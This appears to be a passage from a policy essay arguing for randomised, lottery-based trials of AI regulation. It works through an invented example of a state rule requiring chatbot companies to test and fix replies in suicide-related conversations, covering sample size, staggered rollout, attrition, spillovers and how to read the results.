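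American courts have accepted some unequal treatment when a government is testing a policy. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court let New York test work programmes for welfare recipients in only some districts, holding that the constitutional right to equal protection does not stop a government from trying out a policy on part of the population. A company might still win a legal challenge if the legislature had not clearly authorised the trial, so it is safer to put the lottery in the statute than to leave it to an agency.

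In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) argued that randomised tests of legal policies are likely to produce better information than other evaluations, though they accepted that such tests would not suit every policy. They wanted agencies, once governments had more experience, to publish "randomization impact statements" justifying decisions to implement particular policies. An agency would then have to explain its decision whether it tested a rule or imposed it on everyone without a test.

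Abramowicz and colleagues also thought that laws whose content depends on trial results could help opponents agree. Suppose one party expects AI audits to prevent many failures and the other expects them to produce only paperwork. Both could vote for a bill that runs a trial and keeps the audits only if failures fall by a set amount, since each expects the trial to confirm its prediction. The argument works only if politicians believe their own predictions. A legislator who privately suspects that a rule does little, but wants credit for passing it, has no reason to accept a test. A later legislature could also repeal the clause that made the result binding.

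There is also a dispute over who should run the trials. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) argues that lawyers and judges are wrong to leave experiments to the states. States are tempted to free-ride, and they produce a haphazard patchwork of policies, whereas a proper experiment needs deliberate differences between policies, control of confounding, careful data collection and repetition. The paper argues that the federal government is often better placed to run experiments because it has more money and can co-ordinate trials across the many places where its staff work.

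The main example is soil conservation. When dust storms were stripping farmland, the U.S. Department of Agriculture built research stations in farming areas, tested ways of keeping the soil in place and demonstrated the results to farmers. The methods varied by region, and officials studied both which techniques worked and how to persuade farmers. The programme later became a joint effort with states and local bodies, and has produced hundreds of scientific papers.

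This example challenges economic models in which a national government must do the same thing everywhere. It also bears on preemption, because Congress could keep a comparison group under a national AI law by using a lottery to decide which companies start in the first year and which in the second. Regulators could learn more from such a law than from fifty states acting separately. Wiseman and Owen do not claim that federal experiments are always better. Spillovers are also a smaller problem for soil than for AI, since a new way of ploughing has little effect on a farm three states away.

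### A worked trial of a chatbot rule

Suppose a state wants companies with public chatbots to test them monthly with simulated conversations about suicide and fix any failures they find. Nobody knows whether this would protect real users. The numbers in this example are invented.

The statute defines an incident as a reply that encourages suicide or explains how to do it. An independent evaluator runs the same screening program over each company's records and draws 1,000 real conversations in which a user mentioned suicide. It removes names and other identifying details. Trained readers then count the incidents without knowing whether the company is under the rule. Each company's figure is a rate per 1,000 such conversations, so a popular chatbot doesn't look worse just because more people use it.

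Without the rule, companies average 40 incidents per 1,000 conversations. The standard deviation across companies is 20, so many have a rate between 20 and 60. Legislators decide beforehand that the rule is worth its cost if it prevents at least 10 incidents per 1,000 conversations.

#### How many companies the trial needs

For 80% statistical power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of companies in each group is roughly:

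(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 20² / 10² ≈ 63

That makes 126 companies, which may be more than the state has. Reading more conversations from each company would hardly help, because most of the variation is between companies. Even with 10,000 from each, the standard deviation would fall only from 20 to about 19.

Data from before the rule helps much more. Suppose the evaluator also measures each company's rate in the six months before the rule, and this earlier rate has a correlation of 0.7 with the later one. The earlier rate then predicts about half of the variation between companies (0.7² = 0.49). Adjusting for it reduces the number of companies needed in each group from 63 to about 32 (63 × 0.51).

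This method suits chatbot companies better than frontier developers, because there are few frontier developers. By the same calculation, a trial with ten of them, five in each group, could reliably detect only a fall of about 25 or more from an average of 40, even with the earlier data.

#### Running it

The evaluator collects the first set of figures from January to June 2028. A public lottery in June then picks 32 of the 64 companies to start on 1 July 2028, and the rest start a year later. The evaluator collects the second set from January to March 2029, when the first group has had six months under the rule and the second group has less reason to be preparing for it than it would in June.

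Some companies will close or leave the state during the trial, so starting with about 80 would be wise. The evaluator should report each group's departures as a separate result. If ten companies in the first group stopped offering chatbots and only one in the second did, the rule may have driven companies out. Comparing only the companies that stayed could make the rule look better than it is, since those that left may have had the worst records.

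Many companies build their chatbots on the same few models, so the effects of a duty can spill over from one group to the other. If a company in the first group persuades its supplier to make a model safer, companies in the second group that use the model get the improvement too, and the trial underestimates the effect. The lottery therefore works best for duties that each company can carry out itself, such as adding filters or instructions. For a duty on the models themselves, the lottery would have to choose among suppliers, and there are too few of them.

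#### What each result would mean

With 32 companies in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 incidents either side of the estimate.

| Estimated change per 1,000 conversations | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | −19 to −5 | The rule reduces incidents, probably by about as much as legislators wanted. The second group should start on time. |
| −6 | −13 to +1 | The rule may be worth its cost or may do nothing. The state should delay the second group and measure again. |
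| −2 | −9 to +5 | The rule very probably falls short of the target of 10. The state should drop or redesign it. |
| +8 | +1 to +15 | The rule probably makes replies more dangerous. The state should suspend it and find out why. |

Neither of the middle two results is statistically significant, but they support different decisions because only the third rules out a fall of 10. A statute with the rule "continue if the result is significant" would treat them alike, so the statute should refer to the interval and the target instead.

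The last result is plausible because companies might fix only the failures that their simulated conversations exposed, and make their chatbots worse at handling real conversations. A study that counted how many companies ran the monthly tests would find high compliance and miss the harm.

#### The cost of waiting

If the rule works, delaying it for the second group hurts people. Suppose users mention suicide in 500,000 conversations with that group's chatbots during the extra year. A rule that prevents 10 incidents per 1,000 such conversations would have prevented 5,000 incidents. Supporters of the rule can reasonably ask why those users should go without protection for the sake of a study.

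The answer depends on how confident anyone can be in advance that the rule works. If good evidence already showed that it did, the state should apply it to everyone at once. The state should also do this where a single failure could kill thousands of people, which rules out a trial that leaves half of the frontier developers without a basic safeguard. Nobody yet knows whether the chatbot rule works, and if the trial produced the last result in the table, the delay would have spared users in the delayed group a worse product. The evaluator can also limit the harm by checking the figures halfway through and ending the delay early if the benefit is already clear. That early check needs a stricter threshold, because checking twice increases the probability of finding a striking result by chance. Existing laws on negligence and consumer protection would apply to both groups throughout.

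#### Good behaviour while someone is watching

Companies may take more care because they know the evaluator will read their conversations. In a randomised trial this can't create a difference between the groups by itself, since the evaluator reads both groups' records, but it can hide one. If being watched brings the second group's rate down from 40 to 32, there are fewer incidents left for the rule to prevent, and the trial may underestimate the rule's effect in ordinary conditions.

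It is also possible that the rule works only while someone checks. After the trial, the state could keep picking a few companies at random each year and examining conversations from dates they could not have predicted. A company that can't tell when a check will come has to behave well most of the time, as with the surprise measurements in Gujarat. California's inspections suggest that even occasional random visits can reduce harm.

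#### Results about last year's chatbots

By the time the second group starts, most of the companies will have moved to newer models. A result from early 2029 might be out of date by 2030, and faster trials can only partly solve this. It also helps to choose duties for the trial that don't depend on a particular technology, such as testing a chatbot every month. A duty to block a list of 500 phrases may no longer make sense after the model changes.

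The evaluator can also keep measuring. Suppose the incident rate among companies that have not yet started following the rule falls from 40 to 12 per 1,000 as their suppliers release better models. The rule could then prevent at most 12 incidents per 1,000, however well it worked at first, and legislators would have reason to ask whether it was still worth the cost. The state could find out without starting the whole process again by running a new lottery at each major revision of the rule, with some companies getting the revision a few months before the others.
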